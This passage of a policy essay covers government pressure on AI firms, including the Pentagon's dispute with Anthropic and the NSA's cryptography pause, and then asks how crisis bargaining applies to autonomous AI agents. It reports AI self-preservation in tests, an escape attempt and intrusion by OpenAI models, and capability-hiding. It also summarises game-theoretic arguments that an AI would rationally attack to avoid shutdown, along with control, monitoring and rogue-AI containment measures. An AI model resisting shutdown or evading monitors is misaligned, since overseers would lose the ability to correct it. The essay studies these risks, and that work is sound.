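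| Restricted access to a model or a discovery | Firms can do this themselves; the NSA is considering rules for cryptography |
| Refusing to buy, or ending a contract | Lawful under ordinary procurement rules |
| Excluding a firm from sensitive government systems | Two supply-chain laws allow it under set conditions |
| Compelling a firm to supply the government | The Defense Production Act exists, but its use to remove a supplier's limits on AI is untested |
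| Order to stop or withdraw a model | American courts can enforce existing laws, but developing a dangerous model may break none of them |
| Seizing control of a firm or its model | No American statute clearly allows it |

The European Union has gone further on withdrawal. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the maker of a general-purpose AI model to restrict or withdraw it, and it can fine a company that does not comply.

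The powers near the bottom of the table are older. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president require firms to put government orders ahead of their other business. Two years later, President Truman went further and seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who wanted to take over an AI laboratory would have to explain how the case differed from Truman's.

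The lower steps may be less voluntary than they look. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He does not identify a legal power behind this. A company that depends on the government for contracts and goodwill may treat a request as an order, and courts are unlikely to review the process because it is secret.

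### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company had received a security clearance after 18 months of vetting and had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording from early December until 4 March. Judge Lin describes the private talks as consistently respectful.

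Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

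Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and called the decision final.

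Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day the letter reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that he thought they were "very close here".

### Each side's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses would have a veto. According to CNAS, the Pentagon's position is that it needs the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors. Michael said Anthropic told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He concluded that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" controlled by a company it could not trust.

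Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system, commanders cannot be sure what they can rely on.

Anthropic replied that it did not want to second-guess operations. It thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. It offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Before officials acted, Amodei had also told them that the company did not object to the operation in question.

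Anthropic produced evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and that it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers then shifted from claiming that the company might interfere during an operation to claiming that it might deliver a sabotaged update. The second claim is harder to disprove because AI systems are opaque, although the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

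### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The first, section 3252, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use that supplier for sabotage. The secretary must first find in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, so American law already contains a version of graduated options.

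Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had shown no sign of considering anything less intrusive. Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

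The Pentagon won under the second law, a supply-chain security act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in continuing to use Claude in its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had pointed out at the hearing in May that the AI of three months later would be totally different from the current one. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the same hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

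Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

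### Were the aims limited, and was there a way out?

The Pentagon began with the limited objective of getting Anthropic to agree to a contract term. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers to choose from.

The measures he and Trump announced on 27 February went well beyond that. Excluding Claude from the Pentagon's own systems fits the original aim, and the appeals court upheld this part. But stopping the housing finance agency from using Claude, or forbidding a contractor to buy it for unrelated work, does nothing for military operations. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's objective grew after a refusal, whereas the American objective in Korea had grown after success.

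Anthropic's offer of an orderly handover gave both sides an easy way out. The Pentagon would have lost a model it valued, but it was about to give up that model anyway. Several smaller steps were also available, such as keeping Claude off the new platform while the old agreement ran out.

Publicity made it harder for either side to compromise. After the president had called its staff "nut jobs", Anthropic could hardly accept his terms without looking beaten, and Hegseth had called his own decision final. Yet Michael's email of 4 March suggests that a private deal was within reach. In 1962 a private concession made the public settlement possible, whereas here the public punishment came first and no deal followed. Anthropic had also made compromise harder for itself. Amodei had argued for "bright red lines" in a published essay and discussed the subject in a newspaper interview during the talks,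 and Michael took this as an attempt to use the press as leverage.

The courts offered another way out, but a slow one. Judge Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements, which is fast for a lawsuit. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. The court was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict when the competing harm was a single company's financial loss. Other judges would probably be similarly reluctant in a real emergency, so a company could not count on a court to stop a government in time.

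### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects bank payments, medical records and government secrets. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and another federal body since the summer that their models were advancing faster than expected on the mathematics behind code-breaking. The companies thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not yet done so.

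The joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December gives the two companies' account. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were not shared by the newer "post-quantum" standards, which federal officials want everyone to adopt.

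The statement does not mention a pause. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source says Anthropic paused in October, and both say Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei confirms the request but writes that it is unclear whether every company complied.

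The NSA has not explained its reasons in public and did not answer Reuters' questions. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. These positions are partly compatible because they address different risks. A pause leaves less to steal, but it does not slow a rival doing its own research, and it delays the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders would want to know about.

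The value of the time depends on how fast everyone else changes their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. In December 2025, AISI reported that freely available models were four to eight months behind the leading ones. If that gap also holds for this work, and the main discoveries date from October 2026, others could repeat them between February and June 2027. The two companies might only just be ready by then, and an organisation that still needed several years would not be.

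### A quieter way to apply pressure

On the available evidence, the NSA's objective was narrow. It asked the companies to stop one line of research, not to stop building models. It started with the mildest measure and set no public deadline. When the news came out, the companies could present themselves as responsible discoverers, and the White House circulated their statement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds. This is a good way to let a firm save face, because it appears to be serving the country when it stops.

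The public signals were less successful. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The statements are compatible, since a serious danger need not be immediate, but users deciding whether to replace their software that week needed a single message. Reuters reports that bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically.

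The aim may not stay narrow either. Reuters' sources say the NSA is weighing rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government last tried to control encryption this strictly in the 1990s, and it failed.

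The first-look rule has a particular problem because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. A company that tells the NSA about a weakness early cannot be sure whether the agency will warn the public or use the weakness for spying. By VandeHei's account, the NSA issued its warning in this case sooner than the companies had expected, which is somewhat reassuring.

These cases are not enough to show that quiet requests work and public ultimatums fail. No company is known to have openly refused the NSA, so we don't know how the agency would respond to a refusal. The request to Anthropic also came while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court, which gave it strong reason to avoid a second quarrel. The Pentagon had also asked for more, because it wanted Anthropic to give up two limits that the company regarded as part of its purpose, while the cryptography request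 required companies to give up some research.

### Why a firm may not stop alone

A company that stops a project loses customers and researchers to any rival that carries on. If the rival then builds the same thing, the danger is no smaller. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the choice can look to one of two competing firms. Higher numbers are better for the firm.

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
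|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 2 | −4 |
| Firm continues | 1 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the rival stops, stopping is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) on average, and continuing is worth p. The firm would like both to stop, but stopping is the better choice only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will stop too.

If being the only firm to continue is worth 3, perhaps because the winner would capture most of the market, stopping is worse whatever the rival does, and persuasion will not be enough. A penalty of 2 for continuing would lower the required confidence to about 67 per cent.

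A government can help by asking every firm at once and checking that each complies. The NSA's request to three companies, as Reuters described it, fits this approach. A common request may also ease a legal concern, since competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product can breach competition law. But each firm has to believe that the others have stopped, and VandeHei could not confirm that they had, even from inside sources. The Pentagon instead pressured one supplier while others were ready to replace it.

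No American agency can extend such a promise to foreign laboratories, as the two companies noted in their statement. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework already allowed the company to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A firm may use a competitor's conduct as an excuse, but the logic is the same as for two navies that would each hold fire if the other did. Officials could address this concern by limiting the request to work in which domestic firms are clearly ahead, or by setting an end date.

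### Reporting deadlines

Governments often learn of trouble only when a company tells them, so several have set reporting deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

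The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code that accompanies the act sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The next table compares these limits with two earlier reference points: GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated network, which took 15.4 hours, and a harm that doubles every day.

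| Deadline | Median Astra runs that fit into it | Growth of a harm that doubles daily |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.6 | 2 times |
| 2 days | 3.1 | 4 times |
| 72 hours | 4.7 | 8 times |
| 5 days | 7.8 | 32 times |
| 15 days | 23.4 | about 33,000 times |

Even the shortest deadline is too long to help stop an attack in progress, and it starts only when the company discovers the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement came about eight days after the intrusion ended and about twelve days after the first reported escape attempt. A developer could take that long and still meet a 15-day deadline.

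The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified, although the law separately covers some models that deceive their developers. The cryptography findings were not an incident, since nothing had gone wrong and nobody had been hurt. Yet they were the most important information the companies had to share all year, and the companies appear to have reported them voluntarily.

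These deadlines are better suited to giving regulators a record they can learn from. Shortening them would not by itself provide early warning. A company that has an hour to file a full report will write very little, or will report every odd event to be safe. Requiring an immediate call with whatever the company knows, then a proper report days later, could work better.

### Does protection for disclosure give firms a way out?

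A face-saving exit for a company has to protect it from more than embarrassment. A company that admits it has lost control of a model may face lawsuits, cancelled contracts and new restrictions. A legal safe harbour can remove some of these risks, for instance if officials promise not to use a firm's prompt and honest report as evidence against it.

Suppose disclosing an accident would cost a firm $50 million, while hiding it would cost $400 million if it came out. A firm that cares only about money will disclose if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 50/400, or 12.5 per cent. If protection cuts the cost of disclosure to $20 million, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. The change matters most for accidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover, which are the ones a government most needs to hear about.

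Experts have some sympathy for this approach. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising, and mandatory audits and government restrictions among the least. But they were not enthusiastic about any of the 11, and their doubts about feasibility grew over the rounds. The safe harbours that Romanosky and colleagues recommend are for researchers who look for flaws, which is narrower than protecting the company that caused an accident.

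Protection can also encourage carelessness, because a developer that knows a report will shield it has less reason to prevent the accident. Lawmakers could limit this by protecting only the report and leaving victims free to sue over the harm. The developer would then still have a reason to be careful, but it would also still face much of the cost it hoped to avoid.

No law can protect a firm from its customers' reaction. The joint announcement in December partly dealt with this problem, because neither company could use the news against the other. The weaknesses were also in mathematics that neither company had invented, so nobody could blame them. A company whose own model had attacked a hospital would find it much harder to persuade another company to join its announcement.

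The Pentagon dispute may have made firms warier of disclosure. Part of what Anthropic told officials was a technical judgement that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own. Officials treated the company's public stand as grounds for distrust. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a brief to the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the sanctions would discourage open discussion among the people who best understand the technology. The Pentagon would reply that it had objected to a contractual limit, not a warning. But a firm deciding whether to admit a weakness in its model cannot be sure that officials will make that distinction, and it would be safer relying on a statute that a court can enforce than on an official's promise.

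## How do the principles apply when the other side is an autonomous agent?

Governments and companies can weigh an offer, accept it, and keep to it or face consequences for breaking it. An autonomous agent may be unable to do any of this, and in an emergency nobody may know whether it can. The classical principles of graduated options and face-saving exits depend heavily on whether it can, because the first puts pressure on an opponent who is able to decide to stop, and the second gives that opponent a reason to stop.

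### Orders, malfunctions and aims of its own

A harmful agent may be following human orders, as in GTG-1002's espionage campaign. Anyone who wants to bargain then has to find the people giving the orders, and George's principles apply to those people as usual.

Other agents malfunction, like the ones AISI had to switch off in July 2026. In theory, OpenAI could have ended the Hugging Face intrusion by handing over the test answers its models were trying to get, so the distinction between a faulty agent and one with aims is less clear than it sounds. But a company has no reason to bargain with software it is running itself.

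The remaining case is an agent that keeps pursuing its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and graduated escalation for an AI that deliberately resists control. People can stop an accident by breaking the connection that drives it, whereas an adversary adapts. This is sensible, but officials may have to act before they know which they face. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, Smith and colleagues had players face agents with no known motives, so the players had nothing obvious to offer them. An agent's own account of its motives wouldn't be enough to establish them, because a criminal could tell his software to pose as a rogue AI.

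### Could an agent keep a bargain?

The classical principles would apply to an autonomous agent only if it resembled Khrushchev in 1962 in four ways. His aims were fairly steady, although he increased his demands overnight. He could foresee where a refusal would lead, he believed enough of Kennedy's promises to settle, and his soldiers packed up the missiles when he ordered them to.

An autonomous agent may not have stable aims. It may act as if it has different goals in response to different prompts, so an offer that satisfies it in one setting may mean nothing to it in another. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that this need not rule out every deal. At a minimum, the AI must behave better when people make it offers, and its behaviour must depend on whether they follow through. This is enough for a simple exchange, such as a reward for pointing out a security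 flaw. A crisis settlement needs more, because the agent has to keep to the terms after circumstances have changed.

The ability to foresee consequences is less of an obstacle. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, breaks strategic reasoning down into planning, understanding what others believe, awareness of one's own situation, and deception, and finds that current systems already have much of it. An agent that can understand an ultimatum can also plan how to evade it, while one that can't understand it can't be deterred by threats but is probably easier to switch off.

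Promises to an AI are harder to make credible. Developers routinely put models through invented situations to see what they will do, and researchers have trained models on false facts, so an AI that receives a generous offer has grounds to suspect another test. It also sees only what people show it, whereas Khrushchev could use embassies, spies and newspapers to check whether Kennedy was preparing to invade Cuba.

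People would have similar doubts about the agent's word. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checked 525 promises to send money or goods that AI agents made while doing business with each other in a simulation. The agents kept 31.5 per cent of the promises in ordinary emails and 56.9 per cent of those in emails the researchers classed as misaligned, or about a third overall. They ran on models such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. An agent may break a promise just because it has lost track of it, but it still lets down anyone who relied on that promise.

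### Many copies and one voice

Salib and Goldstein point out that an agent that has copied itself a million times can sensibly be treated as a single decision-maker if the copies have identical goals and can coordinate. Such an opponent would be easier to settle with than a government, since it would have no internal dissenters, such as generals who oppose the deal.

The copies must be able to communicate with each other, however. A government that cuts networks to contain an agent also prevents one copy from telling the others to stop. A copy that missed news of the settlement, much as the crew of B-59 missed the American explanation of the depth charges, would carry on as before.

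Copies also change, as people or other agents modify them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models variants of an AI that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to people, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if σq is less than x, because they lose less to monitors than aligned variants give away. If x is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, for example, monitors have to catch more than 40 per cent of misaligned variants to hold them back.

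If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread among them. Suppose they would catch 80 per cent in a wholly aligned population, and the rate falls in proportion to the aligned share. With the same x and σ, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half the population and take over if they make up more.

A promise that requires sacrifice works like x in this model. The variant that keeps it ends up with less than the variant that ignores it. A settlement with today's agent is therefore little guide to how next month's agent will behave, unless somebody enforces the settlement on the agent's descendants.

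### Pressure on an opponent that may not bargain

George valued graduated options because each step gave the opponent a chance to reconsider. Against an agent that cannot or will not reconsider, each step has to reduce what it can physically do. Gruetzemacher takes his ladder of measures from nuclear strategy, but he says it serves less to send signals here than to keep the response proportionate and settle who must authorise it. At the lowest level, people monitor the system more closely and isolate parts of it, up to a single data centre. At the next, they cut networks and deny the system computing power on a larger scale. At the top, they shut down power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

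Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined the far end of this range for RAND. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe, and considered three measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

One option is to release another AI against the rogue one. Some programs might copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, and others might search for the rogue AI and delete it. The defenders would have an advantage, since they could run their programs in whole data centres while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. This would do less direct damage than the other measures, but people could lose control of the new AI as well. A program with tight restrictions might also lose to an opponent that has none.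 Vermeer thinks this approach is the most likely of these measures to work, though nobody has shown that it would.

Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. The internet also has no central switch. Thousands of organisations in many countries run it, and it is designed to route traffic around failures. The United States might be able to disrupt some of the shared services people use to navigate it, but a capable AI might not need them. Physically disconnecting the busiest exchange points and undersea cables would greatly reduce traffic without stopping it. Meanwhile, payments, public safety services and industrial control systems would fail, and officials would have to track down the AI without using the internet.

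The last measure is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding nuclear weapons in space, which could damage power grids as well as electronics. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded, so nobody can know the effect without trying it. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take about 150 explosions. The damage to power supplies would be enormous, and if the AI survived, people would have crippled the equipment they needed to fight it. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, so George's rule against seeming to start a general war still applies when the target is a machine.

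Vermeer suggests combining the measures, with the pulse as a last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. The combination allows only a few steps of escalation, with large gaps between them. Kennedy could adjust the blockade one ship at a time, but a president cannot test the pulse by exploding a few nuclear weapons in space. The paper is preliminary, and its narrow question excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that needs allies. It gives good reason to distrust the extreme options but is much less informative about the modest ones.

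### When small steps only buy the agent time

Small steps avoid disrupting hospitals and power stations, and they are often enough. However, they also reveal what people know. With Khrushchev, revealing this was the whole point of starting with a small step, but an agent that notices the first step may copy itself elsewhere before the next one.

Suppose investigators find an agent on 40 servers in one building. Disconnecting ten of them to see how the agent reacts would follow the usual advice, but it would give the copies on the other 30 a reason to leave. Disconnecting all 40 at once would interrupt more services but would still be minor compared with anything on Vermeer's list.

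How far the agent has spread is therefore the most important fact. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. A prompt and complete response is most useful in that period. Once the agent is everywhere, no single step will eliminate it. Smaller measures then make sense again if they protect essential services or slow the agent down while people prepare a better response, but they achieve little if nobody is preparing one.

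The agent's ability to replace its losses also matters. If its copies double every day, a measure that removes fewer than half of them each day only slows the growth. Officials would also want to know how capable the agent is, but they should be wary of signs that it is weak. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that a capable AI can gain by appearing weaker than it is, whether or not it is aligned. If officials find that an agent has hidden its ability, they therefore can't conclude that it is hostile. They also can't assume that a small step will be enough against an agent that seems weak.

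Officials would have to make these judgements without agreed standards. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

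De-escalating may be harder than escalating, because nobody can be sure they have accounted for every copy of a program. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary consumer devices, ready to restart when restrictions ease. He would keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. A president who orders a temporary shutdown could therefore have no safe date for ending it.

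### Why both sides might attack

If an agent does have aims and can foresee consequences, an exit might work better than pressure. Salib and Goldstein explain why one is hard to offer. Under current law an AI system is its owner's property, and the owner may retrain it or delete it at will, with the courts and police on his side. An AI whose aims differ from its owner's should expect people to put an end to those aims sooner or later, and people should expect it to resist. Salib and Goldstein use "attack" for either side's attempt to stop the other for good, so the word covers an ordinary shutdown. They give the outcomes these illustrative values:

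| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to attack.

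Salib and Goldstein think the obvious solution, a promise not to switch the AI off, would usually fail. The promise benefits the AI at people's expense, so people would be tempted to break it, especially if they saw the AI growing more powerful. There may also be no terms that both sides would accept. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the deal, people keep using the AI's labour but treat it better than before. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it would do better to rebel, and people must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave it alone. The two shares must therefore total more than 4,000, which is possible if a successful attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999.

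One proposed solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce many small exchanges, such as computing time in return for a new vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, each side gains 5,001 units from 1,667 exchanges. That is slightly more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack, which would end the trade.

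This result depends on how long each side expects the trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which makes later gains count for less, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But with their numbers, even unlimited exchanges may not be enough. If there is a probability d that trade will end after each exchange, the expected total is 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. For an AI that trades once a day, this threshold is about a 20 per cent chance of the arrangement ending within a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but developers replace their models quickly.

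Trust remains a problem even if trade lasts. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking than by trading. Suppose peaceful trade would eventually be worth 6,000 to each side and the other values stay the same. A side then does better by trading only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other will not attack.

The argument also covers only a middle range of AI systems. People can switch off a weak one, and an extremely powerful one may need nothing that people can sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that the middle range could last a long time, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to people. Even if they are right, the legal order they propose would take years to build, and a government that has never traded with an AI can't offer it 1,667 exchanges on the day of an emergency.

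### Paying an AI to cooperate

*Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, comes closer to an offer that somebody could make in a crisis. A schemer is an AI that hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. The proposal concerns a schemer that is too weak to take over and will soon be replaced by a more capable successor, which may well have different aims. Such an AI has poor alternatives to a deal. People would ask it to show how it had deceived them, report security flaws it knew about and stop sabotaging safety research. In return, they would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented its interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had the tools to check whether the AI had kept its word.

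A simple calculation shows why the AI has to be weak for a promise to work. Suppose it values complete control of the future at 100, has a 1 per cent chance of getting it, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that people will keep a promise. Trying to take control is worth 1 to it, so people would have to promise it something worth more than 5. If its chance of success were 30 per cent, they would have to promise something worth more than 150, which exceeds the value of complete control. An AI that would settle for a small share could accept less, but people may not know in advance that they are dealing with one.

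Redwood compares the difficulties of negotiating with an AI to those the political scientist James Fearon identified between states. Rational opponents may fight because each hides what it knows, because they cannot divide what they both want, or because neither can bind itself to a settlement. Redwood considers the last the main obstacle. An AI that opens talks takes a particular risk because, by default, it will not remember its confession, while the company will. Redwood therefore wants companies to promise to compensate models that reveal their misalignment.

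Authority is another obstacle. Kennedy could order the Jupiters out of Turkey, but a technology company cannot commit a government, let alone later generations, to give an AI a share of anything. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon and check, such as payment for evidence of past sabotage. An AI's promise not to seize power is much harder to trade for, because people might not be able to verify it for years. The same essay suggests a sanctuary for AIs that have escaped from a laboratory and would rather retire on an allowance than fight. This is the nearest equivalent to the pledge not to invade Cuba, since it would give an escaped agent an acceptable way to stop. But if the agent can spend its allowance freely, it could also use the money for another attempt.

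### Keeping retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models have taken harmful actions in tests where they faced replacement and had no other recourse. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists such self-preserving behaviour among the warning signs researchers have already observed.

Anthropic gave this as one reason for a modest promise in November 2025. It promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on them. Its documentation page, *Model deprecations*, repeats the promise to keep weights.

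Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic kept the model available to paying users and, because it had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. Anthropic admits that such interviews are imperfect guides because a model's answers depend on the setting and on whether it trusts the company.

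Anthropic's promise to store models makes a shutdown reversible. An AI that mainly values its own survival would then have less reason to resist, much as Khrushchev could withdraw his missiles more easily once the United States had pledged not to invade Cuba. The promise also costs little to keep, and a record of keeping it might make later promises more believable. But it offers little to an AI that mainly wants to change something in the world, because a stored model can't act. It also lasts only as long as Anthropic does and doesn't cover other companies' models.

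### Would deals reward threats?

A government that pays an agent to release a power grid shows other agents, and criminals who run agents, that this kind of extortion works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to make binding commitments can help AI systems cooperate but can also make extortion and brinkmanship more effective. An agent that has visibly bound itself to destroy something unless it gets what it demands is harder to dissuade than one that might be bluffing.

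Kennedy's concessions over Cuba were open to the same objection. But few governments could have copied Khrushchev's method, while anyone with the same model can copy an agent's method within hours.

The objection applies most to ransom and least to help given before any threat. Anthropic stores every model it has released, whether or not the model complains, so a model would gain nothing by threatening. Redwood's payments mostly reward an AI for confessing, although this might give an AI a reason to create problems to confess. A government could lower the risk by paying only for information about harm that has not yet happened and by refusing to bargain over systems an agent has already seized, though the refusal would be very hard to maintain if the agent had seized hospitals.

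### Does the system have interests?

People could also be offering terms to a system that has no interests. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of characters who fear death, so if it pleads not to be switched off, it may only be imitating them. A government that took the plea seriously might waste hours negotiating.

Salib and Goldstein reply that their argument requires only that an AI behaves as if it has goals and responds to incentives, not that it is conscious or can suffer. This is a fair answer, and it makes the question partly testable. A developer could offer a model small rewards, keep some promises and break others, and see whether its behavior changes in ways that imitation would not explain. Officials who encounter an unknown agent during an emergency would have no such record, and would be wise to keep disconnecting machines while they talked to it.

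An agent may have something like interests, but it has no voters, allies or generals to save face with, while the people negotiating with it do. A president who gave an agent something in return for stopping would have to explain this to Congress and to the families of anyone it had killed, and might prefer a riskier measure that looked tougher. Kennedy solved a similar problem by keeping part of the Cuban missile deal secret. Secrecy would have an added drawback in a deal with an AI, because other AI systems could not learn from the deal that people keep their promises.

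## What can be decided before an AI emergency begins?

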